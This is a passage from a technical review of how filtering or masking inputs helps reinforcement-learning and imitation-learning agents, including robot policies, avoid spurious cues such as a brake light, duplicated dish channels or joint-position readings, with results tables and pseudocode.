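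The agent observes a stack of 15 × 15 grids of zeros and ones rather than a picture. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, and D identical grids mark the dish. The main experiments used D = 6. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra copies because they wanted a clear case of an agent pursuing the wrong object, and without the copies nothing in the input would favour the dish over the cheese.

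The experiments then varied D, the number of dish grids. With one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust, even when very few training mazes separated the cheese from the dish. With more grids, the agent became much more likely to go to the dish at test, although the extra grids were copies of the first and added no information.

The linear arithmetic from the Sonic section suggests a reason. If each grid counts as an equally strong cue, the dish gets half of the weight with one grid and 6/7 with six. When the objects are apart, the dish with six grids would attract the agent six times as strongly as the cheese. Real networks are not linear, so the exact share will differ, but the experiment found an effect in the same direction.

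Size has a similar effect in image networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that an image classifier favoured the feature that covered more pixels, even when it was the less reliable one (the section "Why a shortcut can survive the filter" covers general theories of such preferences). In a computer image, yellow is made from two colour channels, red and green. The yellow gem therefore matches the training goal in two channels and a red line matches it in only one, which may have helped the gem in the original test.

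The comparison between six grids and one also tests a partial mask. A filter that blanked five of the six dish grids would not make any two mazes look the same, so by the argument about the ceiling on reward, it would not reduce the reward the agent could earn. But it would make the agent less likely to pursue the dish. A filter can therefore change what an agent learns without hiding any information, as OneHot's new encoding did in the key-and-door maze. To rule out the shortcut, the filter would have to blank all six grids, because each one gives the dish's complete position.

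Training more often on mazes that separate the cheese from the dish can also offset the extra dish grids. With six dish grids, ordinary training taught the agent to go to the cheese once about 1% of the training mazes were of this kind. When only 0.1% were, the agent gradually improved if training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. With still fewer, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that identify the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and train on those more often. An agent that heads for the dish does badly whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods select such mazes. They worked about equally well however many grids encoded the dish.

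## Learning which inputs to hide

Blanking all six dish grids would have stopped the mouse from heading for the dish, but someone first had to know the dish was the misleading cue. Since 2019, researchers have looked for ways to choose automatically which inputs to hide. Some run experiments to identify the inputs a policy should ignore. Others hide objects at random during training, or train a mask over the inputs together with the policy to raise reward.

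### A brake light on the dashboard

The search for which inputs to hide began in imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. One receives an image of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. This mistake is called causal confusion.

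More recordings of the same driver would not expose this problem. Suppose the driver alternates between 20 steps of braking and 20 steps without, and the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous step. The rule "brake only when the light is on" is right in 38 of 40 steps, or 95%, on both old and new recordings. But once the network drives, its own actions control the light. If it starts without braking, the light stays off and the network never brakes.

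The same symptoms appeared in a driving study that de Haan and colleagues cite, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some networks in the study also received the car's past positions. They predicted held-out actions better than networks without this history, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in five tasks. They added it as an extra number in two simple control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and as a digit in the corner of the screen in three Atari games. Policies with this information needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions more accurately than policies without the digit but played worse.

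### Choosing a mask by trial runs

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible masks, so training a separate policy for each is impractical. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with all of them. At each training step they drew a random mask, hid the inputs it marked, and gave the network the mask as well, so that it could tell a hidden input from one whose value happened to be zero. They then searched for the best mask by letting the policy act:

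```
train:
    for each recorded observation x and action a:
        G = random mask               # 1 = visible, 0 = hidden
        adjust f so that f(x * G, G) predicts a

choose:
    w = 0 for every input
    repeat:
        draw a mask G, favouring inputs with a high w
        play one episode with f(x * G, G); record the reward
        refit w by linear regression of reward on G
    return the mask that shows the inputs with w > 0
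```

The regression makes the search manageable because 30 inputs have about a billion possible masks but only 30 values of w to estimate. The regression assumes that the effects of the inputs add up, which fails when either of two inputs would be enough on its own.

The trial runs reveal that the brake light is misleading because the policy now controls it. With a mask that leaves the light visible, the car doesn't brake and so earns little reward. If trial runs are possible but rewards are not available, the method can instead query the demonstrator about the situations in which actions differ most between masks. It then chooses the mask whose actions best match the demonstrator's answers.

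On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough, and the chosen masks hid the previous action and kept the inputs that mattered. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first had to turn each image into a list of numbers that could be masked separately. They used a β-VAE, a network that compresses images in a way that encourages each number to capture a separate feature of the scene. The first version of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* gives the rewards of the best models after 1,000 trial episodes:

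| Input | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed image, no digit | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Compressed image with digit | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Compressed image with digit, chosen mask | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The mask recovered 96% of the lost performance in Pong and about half in Enduro. In UpNDown, it did better than the version without the digit. Questioning the demonstrator did not work on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for reward.

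The method needs each input to represent one thing. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each mixed the car's state with its previous action. Reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to the demonstrator.

The trial runs must also break the link between the misleading cue and the right action. They do this for the brake light, but not for colour in the three mazes with red, green and blue doors, where an agent that saw only the colour would still earn the full reward. They also leave the link intact for the opponent's paddle in Pong. In that game, the mask chosen by de Haan and colleagues' method hid the digit and kept the ball and both paddles. The demonstrator was a trained PPO agent and may have followed the opponent's paddle too.

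*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests used simplified environments with a misleading cue added by hand. Its method addresses the narrower problem of policies that copy the previous action, and needs only recordings.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mask search to a simulated robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Six other cubes were present in training, and a standard policy did much worse when the researchers removed them. A policy with a mask did far better, although it masked the outputs of an ordinary image network with no attempt to separate the features. Chen and colleagues also prove that a learner can work out how actions depend on the inputs even when the inputs influence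 one another, but the proof doesn't show how a mask could remove the extra cubes if every feature mixed them with the red one. The same problem arose with the rotated MountainCar inputs.

### Varying the starting state

Trial runs can be dangerous, and rewards or a patient demonstrator may be unavailable. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) found a mask without needing any of these, by choosing the states in which demonstrations begin.

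At the first step there is no previous action for the brake light to show. If researchers also draw the starting state at random, the light's first reading is unrelated to it. An input that the demonstrator really uses, such as the view of a pedestrian, does depend on the starting state, and so do the demonstrator's next few actions. The method therefore keeps an input only if some part of the starting state passes two tests:

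1. It is statistically related to the input's first value.
2. It is statistically related to at least one of the demonstrator's first H actions.

Both tests use Hoeffding's D, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. The method masks an input unless at least one part of the starting state passes both tests for that input.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks an input the demonstrator uses. The proof requires four assumptions:

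- The demonstrator and the system follow the same rules at every step.
- The demonstrator responds only to observations that reflect the system's true state.
- Any response begins within H steps.
- The probabilities involved vary smoothly, which is a technical condition.

The guarantee runs in one direction only, so a misleading input may stay visible.

The tests used two simulated tasks. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, a square in the corner turned green or red to show the demonstrator's last push. A β-VAE compressed each image to three numbers, one of which captured the square's colour, and the method masked that number. In Reacher, which requires moving a jointed arm to a target, the position of a red dot showed the last two motor commands. In both tasks the masked policy did much better than ordinary behavioural cloning. In CartPole it did nearly as well as a policy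 trained with the corner covered by hand, but in Reacher a gap remained, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the dot from the arm.

The demonstrator still has to start from states drawn from the whole range of possibilities, which on a real road would include starts just in front of a pedestrian. The method also needs a record of the true state, such as the positions and speeds that a simulator stores.

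A cue that reflects the starting state is harder to remove than a brake light. If red always means a north door, colour passes both tests along with the door's position. Colour would be masked only if researchers varied it separately from position, but those demonstrations would already show a learner that colour is unreliable.

### Random actions before training

In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) test which inputs an agent's actions affect before reinforcement learning begins, then mask the rest. They record 80 runs with smooth, wave-like actions and 80 with random ones. They measure how much each input changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and keep it if the two sets of runs differ by more than chance would explain. The test takes 32,000 simulation steps, or two to three minutes on one processor core.

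They added up to 100 useless inputs to six simulated control tasks. The table shows average rewards for four of the tasks with 50 useless inputs.

| Task | Useful inputs | Agent sees everything | Agent uses the mask | Agent sees only useful inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 6 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| Finger | 9 | 365 | 587 | 775 |
| Walker | 24 | 902 | 792 | 785 |

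The mask made the largest difference where useless inputs heavily outnumbered useful ones. In Walker, which had only about two useless inputs for each useful one, the agent did well without a mask.

Some of the useless inputs drifted with elapsed time, like the clock in Sonic. The test removes such inputs because no action can change a clock. But it would keep the brake light, because braking turns it on, and hide a traffic light, which a driver needs but can't control. Liu and colleagues' rule works when the inputs an agent controls are also the ones it needs, and their benchmark meets that condition by design.

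### Hiding whole objects at random

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, took a different approach that requires only recorded demonstrations. They first showed that causal confusion also occurs without a planted cue. They trained policies to copy a demonstrator in ordinary Pong, with the score at the top of the screen either visible or masked:

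| Training images | Tested with score visible | Tested with score masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score visible | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Score masked | 15.9 | 16.6 |

Masking the score during training raised the result on the normal game by almost 13 points, out of a range of 42. The masking also helped when the score was visible again at test, so this filter could be switched off after training.

Their method, OREO, doesn't require anyone to point out the score. It first trains a network called a VQ-VAE to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Areas that look alike, such as the paddles or the background, tend to receive the same or similar codes. OREO then trains the policy by behavioural cloning. At each step, it drops each code independently with probability 0.5 and hides all the areas that share a dropped code. OCCAM's object masks always show every object, whereas OREO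 keeps hiding different ones, so the policy can't depend on any single object. Nothing is hidden during testing.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the demonstrator's previous action printed on the screen. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

| Method | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout (hides single units) | 79.0% | 47.4% |
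| DropBlock (hides square blocks) | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO (hides objects) | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO beat plain cloning in 25 of the 27 games and DropBlock in 21. The medians are much closer than the means, so much of OREO's lead comes from large gains in a few games. De Haan and colleagues' method scored a mean of 71.7% without its trial runs, and Park and colleagues found that adding them helped only slightly. They suspect that the β-VAE didn't separate the contents of these images well. OREO also helped in the driving simulator CARLA, where the success rate on routes with one turn rose from 43% to 70%.

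Hiding whole objects helps keep an object from gaining influence just because it occupies more inputs. Suppose a linear policy receives one cheese input and six dish inputs that always agree, and training hides inputs half the time, doubling the visible ones to compensate. If training hides each input independently, the best solution gives all seven a weight of 1/8, so the dish has six times the influence of the cheese. If it hides the six dish inputs together, the cheese and the dish each get a total weight of 1/3.

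Hiding objects therefore stops a cue from gaining influence through size or repetition, but the dish still has half of the influence. Pfrommer and colleagues also object that this kind of training weakens a policy's reliance on a misleading cue without eliminating it. OREO treats the ball and the score alike and has no way to identify which one the policy should use.

### Training the mask on reward

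A third group of methods trains the mask and the policy by the same procedure. In Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues' *MaDi* (2024), a small network assigns every pixel in each frame a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by these numbers darkens some areas before the rest of the agent receives it. The agent's critic, a network that predicts future reward, supplies the training signal. If the mask hides a pixel useful for predicting reward, the critic's predictions get worse and training makes the pixel visible again.

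This explains only why useful pixels stay visible. Useless background pixels do no harm in a plain training scene, where they never change, so there is no benefit to hiding them. Grooten and colleagues therefore blended random photographs into half of the images used to train the critic. The correct prediction stayed the same when the background varied, so hiding the background made the critic's task easier.

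They trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, then tested them with unfamiliar videos playing behind the scene. An experiment with and without each component shows that the mask depends on the photographs:

| Training images | Without mask | With mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 175 | 183 |
| Photographs blended in | 481 | 664 |

On plain images the mask added only 8 points, which is within the noise. The photographs added 306 points without a mask, and the mask added another 183. MaDi also did best on a real robot arm that had to reach a red dot on a monitor while videos played around it. At the end of its attempts it earned 0.74 per step, compared with 0.47 for the same method without a mask. It had earned 1.95 on a plain screen, so it still lost most of its reward when the videos played.

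*A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) trains a single mask that stays the same for every observation, whereas MaDi's mask changes from frame to frame. The fixed mask is a true input pre-filter once training ends. Each input is multiplied by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at one half. Training adjusts the gates using either the policy's objective or the critic's. Training a shared mask on both at once reduced reward almost to zero.

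The gates were tested on 12 simulated control tasks with 40 useless inputs. Half of these inputs were random noise, and the other half were fixed combinations of the agent's actions. With three standard learning algorithms, the gates brought average reward close to that of agents that received only the useful inputs. The gates did better than MaDi's changing mask with one algorithm and about as well with another. In Reacher, nearly every gate ended close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the gates stayed between these values, though those for useful inputs still tended to be higher.

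A nearly closed gate still passes information. If it multiplies an input by 0.01, different observations still produce different values, and later layers can multiply those values by 100. Such masks make a feature harder to use, whereas painting every key grey prevents the agent from using key colour at all.

### Two cues that earn the same reward

In these methods, maximising reward favours closing the gate on noise, but not on a spurious feature that stays useful throughout training. A small example with Senapati and Hanna's gates shows the difference.

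Suppose the right output is a number x, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model receives x and a second input d, and computes

output = w₁g₁x + w₂g₂d

where w₁ and w₂ are ordinary weights and g₁ and g₂ are the gates. Each gate is g = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training adjusts θ in small steps of size η to reduce half the average squared error.

If d is noise with the same variance as x, it can only add error. Gradient descent then changes its gate by

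θ₂ ← θ₂ − η (w₂g₂)²(1 − g₂)

The amount subtracted is never negative, so the gate closes for as long as d affects the output.

If d is instead an exact copy of x in training, the error depends only on the sum of the two contributions, e = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ − 1. The update becomes

θ₂ ← θ₂ − η e w₂g₂(1 − g₂)

While the output is too small, e is negative, and the gate on the misleading input opens if its weight is positive. As in Song and colleagues' linear problem, learning stops once e reaches zero. Starting with every weight and gate at one half, training ends as follows:

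| Second input in training | Gate on x | Gate on d | Contribution of x | Contribution of d | Cost if d is noise at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy of x | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the weight on d falls to zero before its gate has closed very far. In the second row, both gates open equally, and the model's loss is half what it would be if it always answered 0. If d were twice as large as x, the gate on d would open further than the gate on x. If x were noisy and d were exact, training would favour the misleading input, as may happen with Pong's flickering ball.

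A penalty on open gates wouldn't solve this, because the model could drop either input without losing reward. Shrinking the maze agent's encoder didn't help for the same reason.

Neither MaDi nor the 2026 gates have been tested this way. Grooten and colleagues trained MaDi on plain scenes and random photographs, so nothing in the background predicted reward. They define a distraction as a pixel whose value doesn't affect the best action or its expected reward. The closest thing to a spurious cue in their experiments was the floor, which was visible in training but missing from the harder test. MaDi's average reward was 863 on an easier test that kept the floor and 664 on the harder one, but the harder test also used more videos, so the floor's effect is unclear.

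Senapati and Hanna's inputs based on the agent's actions look more like a brake light. But in reinforcement learning there is no demonstrator to copy, so an agent gains nothing by repeating its last action. By construction, none of the 40 added inputs affected the reward or the useful part of the state. The experiments show that training on reward can remove irrelevant inputs, but they do not show whether it can remove an input that the agent could use as a shortcut.

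*DeGuV* (2025), a later method that learns to mask pixels for robot control, also assumes that distractions leave the best achievable reward unchanged. Robot demonstrations can easily violate this assumption. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. In every demonstration, the robot can find the cup by looking at the bowl.

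To choose between the cup and the bowl, a learner needs information from another source. A person can supply it by removing an input, as some roboticists do with joint positions (covered in "Robot policies with some sensor inputs removed"). *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look, assuming that they look at what matters, and improves OREO's results when the two are combined. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language to decide which inputs matter when a robot learns a reward function from demonstrations. During training, it adds random noise to the other inputs and penalises any resulting change in the predicted reward. Setting those inputs to zero instead would lose useful information whenever the choice of inputs was wrong.

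## Robot policies with some sensor inputs removed

A robot arm usually receives camera images along with readings of its own position, such as its joint angles or hand height. These readings are precise and compact, but in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that robots trained by imitation relied on them too heavily, so they removed all the position readings in both training and testing.

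### A table that is always 80 cm high

In Zhao and colleagues' main task, a robot picks up a pen and puts it in a holder. Human operators recorded 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data. The table was always 80 cm high and the holder always stood in the same place, while the pen's position varied within a small area. They used the demonstrations to fine-tune π0, a vision-language-action model. Such models take images and a written instruction as input and output movements.

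The table height never changed, so the hand's height reading reliably indicated when to close the gripper. A policy could replay a path from its position readings without using the camera to judge the table's height. With the table at 72 cm, this shortcut would close the gripper 8 cm above the pen, and at 90 cm it would drive the hand into the table.

The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials at each height.

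| Position readings | Wrist cameras | 80 cm (training height) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | one normal | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by hand | one normal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Noise added | one normal | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Removed | one normal | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed | two wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Shifting the readings manually means correcting them for the change in table height, so that the robot's hand just above a 90 cm table gives the reading it would have given just above an 80 cm one. The camera images still showed a table at an unfamiliar height, so the perfect scores show that the readings caused the failure. They don't show that the policy had begun to judge height from the images, because the correction makes the shortcut work again by fitting the memorised path to the new table. The correction also requires someone to measure the table.

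The noise changed the height reading by up to 5 cm in either direction, making it less reliable. The noise helped more at 72 cm than at 90 cm, which is further from the training height.

More varied demonstrations helped little. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations at each of ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm and kept the readings as an input. The resulting policy succeeded in 11.7% of trials at 72 and 90 cm, compared with 63.3% with added noise and 98.3% with the readings removed. All of these policies used wide-angle cameras.

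Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, suggests one reason. Demonstrators know where the object is and steer towards it (the section "Hiding the task from the demonstrator" covers what happens when they don't know), so partway through a demonstration the hand's position indicates where the object is, even if the object starts somewhere new each time. Once the policy is in control, the hand's position indicates only where the policy has been heading, much as the brake light reflected the network's own braking.

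Malili measured this effect in simulated tasks where the policy received the object's coordinates, with random noise added in training. The policy's response to those coordinates shrank to a fraction

α = V ÷ (V + s²)

of its normal strength, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and √V is the typical error when the policy infers the object's position from the robot's own. In a task that involved fitting a nut onto a peg, noise of 12 mm reduced α to 0.23. This implies that the policy treated the robot's position as a guide to the nut's location accurate to about 6.5 mm. Malili's policies did not use camera images, so the explanation is only suggestive for the pen task.

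### Results on other tasks

Across their real-world tasks, Zhao and colleagues report that removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. For the pen task, a horizontal shift meant moving the holder by 5 or 10 cm. In two harder tasks, they left the ordinary wrist cameras in place and moved either the robot's arms or the target:

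| Task | With readings | Without readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding a shirt | 18.3% | 83.4% |
| Fetching a bottle from a refrigerator | 11.7% | 78.4% |

The data for these tasks included 10,000 demonstrations, about 80 hours in total, so a large dataset did not prevent the problem either. Two other policy types, ACT and Diffusion Policy, showed the same pattern on the pen task.

Removing the readings barely changed success under training conditions. The robots completed every trial of the three pick-and-place tasks with or without them, and average success on the simulated benchmark LIBERO was 93.8% with them and 94.5% without. As in the toy world of coloured digits, good performance in training could not show which cue the policy used.

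### Relative actions and a full view of the task

Removing the readings worked only under two conditions. First, the policy must output relative movements of the hand, such as "2 cm down". A policy that outputs absolute positions can learn to send the hand to the same coordinates every time, even without position readings.

Relative changes in joint angles also fail. When the hand is just above the table, the wrist camera's view is about the same whether the table is 80 cm or 90 cm high, so the policy commands the same joint rotations. But the arm is bent differently at the two heights, so the same rotations move the hand along a different path. Zhao and colleagues tested absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles and relative joint angles. All three succeeded every time in training conditions but never at new table heights or with the holder moved. Filtering the input is therefore not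 enough if the output format ties the policy to the training positions.

The other condition is that the cameras must show everything the task requires. An ordinary wrist camera, with a field of view of 87° × 58°, sometimes loses sight of the target. Zhao and colleagues mounted two cameras with a field of about 120° × 120° on each hand, one above and one below. They then cropped or masked these images to imitate weaker set-ups:

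| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | Success at new heights | Success with holder moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | yes | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| One normal | yes | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| Two normal | yes | 92.0% | 40.0% |
| One wide-angle | yes | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Two wide-angle | yes | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Two wide-angle | no | 100% | 100% |

In *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (2022), removing the position readings reduced success to zero because the images alone did not fully show the state of the task.

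### Removing the overhead camera

The best results came from removing the overhead camera as well as the readings. The difference was larger in three harder versions of the pen task:

| Change from training | With overhead camera | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table raised to 100 cm | 0% | 100% |
| Holder twice as high | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Holder moved 20 cm | 0% | 80.0% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the overhead camera, because moving the table or holder produces overhead images unlike any in training. The wrist cameras move with the hand, so they can still get a familiar view once the hand is near its target. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, the policy would be over-specific, because it is disrupted by an unfamiliar image that it doesn't need.

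The overhead camera could also have provided the same positional shortcut as the deleted readings. It shows the hand's position relative to a fixed scene, and the holder never moved in training. A policy without the readings could therefore still learn to release the pen whenever the hand reached a certain spot in the image.

Zhao and colleagues did not test this possibility. A policy with only the overhead camera succeeded every time in training conditions, so that camera, like the scoreboard in Sonic, was enough to complete the training task. The policy's low scores in the new conditions could come from a shortcut or from unfamiliar images. It would help to know how the robot failed. Releasing the pen over the holder's old position would suggest a shortcut, while erratic movements would suggest that the unfamiliar images were the problem.

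Evidence from a humanoid robot makes the shortcut plausible. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, studied a robot that should pick up an apple with the nearer hand. In one starting pose, it repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple was on the left. They point out that the starting pose reaches the policy through the cameras as well as the position readings, because the robot's arms are visible in the images. Changing a few of the starting joint angles altered the preference, but this changed both the readings and the images, so it doesn't show which mattered. Adding demonstrations from nearby poses raised success from 30% to 75% at one difficult starting pose.

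Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, had already found that a fixed camera can hurt generalisation, even when the position readings remain. They used 360 demonstrations to train a real robot arm to grasp a sponge. In training conditions, policies succeeded 85% of the time with either a fixed camera or a wrist camera. With new table heights, surface textures and stray objects, average success fell to 20% with the fixed camera and 52% with the wrist camera.

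The fixed view was still needed in simulated tasks where the target started outside the wrist camera's view. For these, Hsu and colleagues kept both cameras but penalised the network for passing on information from the fixed one. Across six tasks with new object positions, average success rose from 67.4% to 84.4%. Unlike the smaller encoders in the maze experiment, this penalty applied only to the fixed camera, which encouraged the network to use the wrist view when either view was enough.

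### The case for position readings

Other researchers have found that position readings are useful if the policy receives or learns from them in the right way. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and notes that the conflicting findings come from different models, data and test procedures.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the best-supported defence in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* They agree that simply adding the readings does harm, but attribute this to the training process. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the image, while the reading for the gripper's opening changes noticeably. Gradient descent therefore reduces the training error fastest by relying on the readings, and the visual part of the network learns too little.

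To find out when this matters, they let a policy that used only images control the robot, then handed control for ten steps to a policy that used both images and readings. The switch did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but it lowered success when the movement was about to change, for instance when the robot had to locate the part it was assembling.

Their method, GAP, estimates from the recorded motion how likely each moment is to be such a transition. When a transition is likely, it makes smaller training updates to the part of the network that processes the readings, so the visual part has to learn more. The readings stay in the input throughout. The table shows averages of their published success rates in simulation.

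| Input and training | Eight tasks, usual object positions | Four tasks, new object positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images only | 72.6% | 58.0% |
| Images and readings | 62.8% | 42.8% |
| Images and readings, with readings hidden at random in training | 73.3% | – |
| Images and readings, trained with GAP | 80.7% | 69.0% |

On six real-world tasks, the robots succeeded in 76 of 120 trials with images alone, 52 with the readings added, and 99 with GAP. These results suggest that position readings need not limit generalisation. The readings seem most useful in precise work, such as threading, and when something blocks the camera's view of the target. However, the new object positions are more like the moved pen holder than the raised table, so it is unclear how well GAP would work for a policy trained at only one table height.

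Hiding the readings at random did much better in *SLA* (2026), which evaluated a robot model on 50 simulated tasks:

| Share of training samples with readings hidden | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 38.1% |
| 25% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Removing the readings entirely worked better than always showing them, but hiding them 25% of the time worked better still. Results were uneven between 25% and 100%, which suggests that chance affected individual results, so the best share to hide is uncertain. The gap between 0% and 25% is harder to attribute to chance because it is so large.

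Readings can also help when the camera moves. *Adapt3R* (2025) tests a method that builds a three-dimensional picture of the scene around the robot's hand. Removing the readings made little difference with the camera in its original position. After a large camera shift, an ACT policy succeeded 76.0% of the time with readings and 45.2% without, and two other types of policy showed similar losses. Moving the camera makes the images unfamiliar but leaves the readings correct, so the readings are the more dependable cue. Zhao and colleagues instead moved the table and the objects, which made the readings misleading.

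Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tried a filter that keeps the useful part of the position readings, which is how far the robot has moved from its starting point. Their robot slides along two rails behind a shop's shelves and sets fallen bottles upright. At the start of each episode, the filter records the robot's position on the rails and subtracts it from every later reading. Episodes that differ only in the robot's starting position therefore produce identical readings. The team trained the policies on 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours of data.

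| Rail readings | Familiar conditions | New positions and bottles | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Relative to the start | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Removed | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The test of absolute readings in new conditions ended early because the robot moved dangerously. Relative readings gave the best results, but their success rate halved in new conditions, while that of the policy without rail readings did not fall. With about 40 trials per policy, the difference between 37.5% and 20% could be due to chance. The advantage of relative readings was clearer on a finer score that gave up to four points for progress through the task, at 3.12 against 2.41. The policies also encoded their actions differently, so the readings may not account for the whole difference.

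Subtracting the starting position works when the robot and its target shift together, as they do when the robot moves to another shelf. It would not help if the robot started in its usual place and only the pen holder moved, because the readings would be the same as in training and the memorised path would still lead to the holder's old position.

### Filters for a policy that is already trained

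Retraining a large robot model is expensive, so some researchers leave the policy alone and edit its camera images while it works. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, edit only regions that are irrelevant to the task and still affect the robot's movements. Their method, BYOVLA, works as follows:

```
at the start of an episode:
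    regions = irrelevant objects and backgrounds, listed by GPT-4o
    for each region r:
        disturb r: blur an object, or add noise to a background
        d = average change in the planned movement
        if d is at least the threshold:
            object:      paint it out
            background:  try neutral colours until d is low enough
```

The threshold is 2 mm of movement for objects and 1 mm for backgrounds. A separate image model finds the exact outline of each region, and another adds plausible background to fill the gap left by an object.

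The robot model Octo had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. Five stray objects cut its 67% success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it to about the original level. Changing the colour of the tiles also lowered success, and recolouring them in the image raised it by about 25 points. A second model, OpenVLA, had to put an aubergine in a pot. Distractions cut its success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points, though with 15 trials per condition that gain could be due to chance.

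Octo performed worse with every irrelevant object painted out than with only those that affected its movements painted out. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training scenes contained clutter, so an emptied scene differed from its training data. The edits took about two seconds, which is acceptable once per episode in a still scene but too slow for every frame.

A successor, *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026), uses the instruction to identify which objects to keep, instead of testing the policy's sensitivity. For "put spoon on towel", it protects the spoon, the towel and the robot. An image model then looks for possible distractors, such as forks and spatulas, and the filter paints them out.

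The main difficulty is that the image model may mistake a spatula for the spoon. The method therefore subtracts the model's confidence that an object is a spatula from its confidence that the object is a spoon. An object rated 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula scores −0.3, and the real spoon should score higher.

The researchers tested π0 in simulation with 18 distractors resembling the spoon, using 200 episodes for each version of the filter:

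| Filter | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% |
| Full method | 77.5% |
| Distractors filled with an average colour | 56.5% |
| No check for mistaken targets | 65.0% |
| No protection for the robot's image | 73.0% |

The average-colour fill hides the same distractors as the full method but recovers less than half as much success. This supports the idea that a filter for a trained policy has to both remove the distraction and produce images like those in training. In a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the filtered policy consistently did worse than the unfiltered one. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues suggest that some clutter helped the policy because it resembled the training scenes, and that painting objects out sometimes distorted the image.

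Painting out objects can also remove ones the instruction depends on. *IA-VLA* (2025) considers scenes with several copies of the same object, where the robot needs to see the other copies to work out which one the instruction means. If a filter removed the other cups, an instruction to take the middle cup of three would no longer make sense.

A filter added after training cannot change what the policy has learned. It suits irrelevant features, such as a stray fork, because the policy can already do the task without them. It is less suited to shortcuts, because deleting the height reading from the finished pen policy, for example, would remove the input it relied on without training it to use the camera. Shifting the reading by hand worked because it restored the conditions under which the shortcut succeeds. *Homeward* (2026) proposes a similar repair for images, which reconstructs the view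 from the original position after someone has moved the camera and passes that view to the unchanged policy.

*CodeGraphVLP* (2026) avoids the mismatch between fine-tuning and test images by blacking out everything except the relevant objects in both. The policy therefore cannot learn to depend on the objects that the filter hides.

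## Hiding the task from the demonstrator

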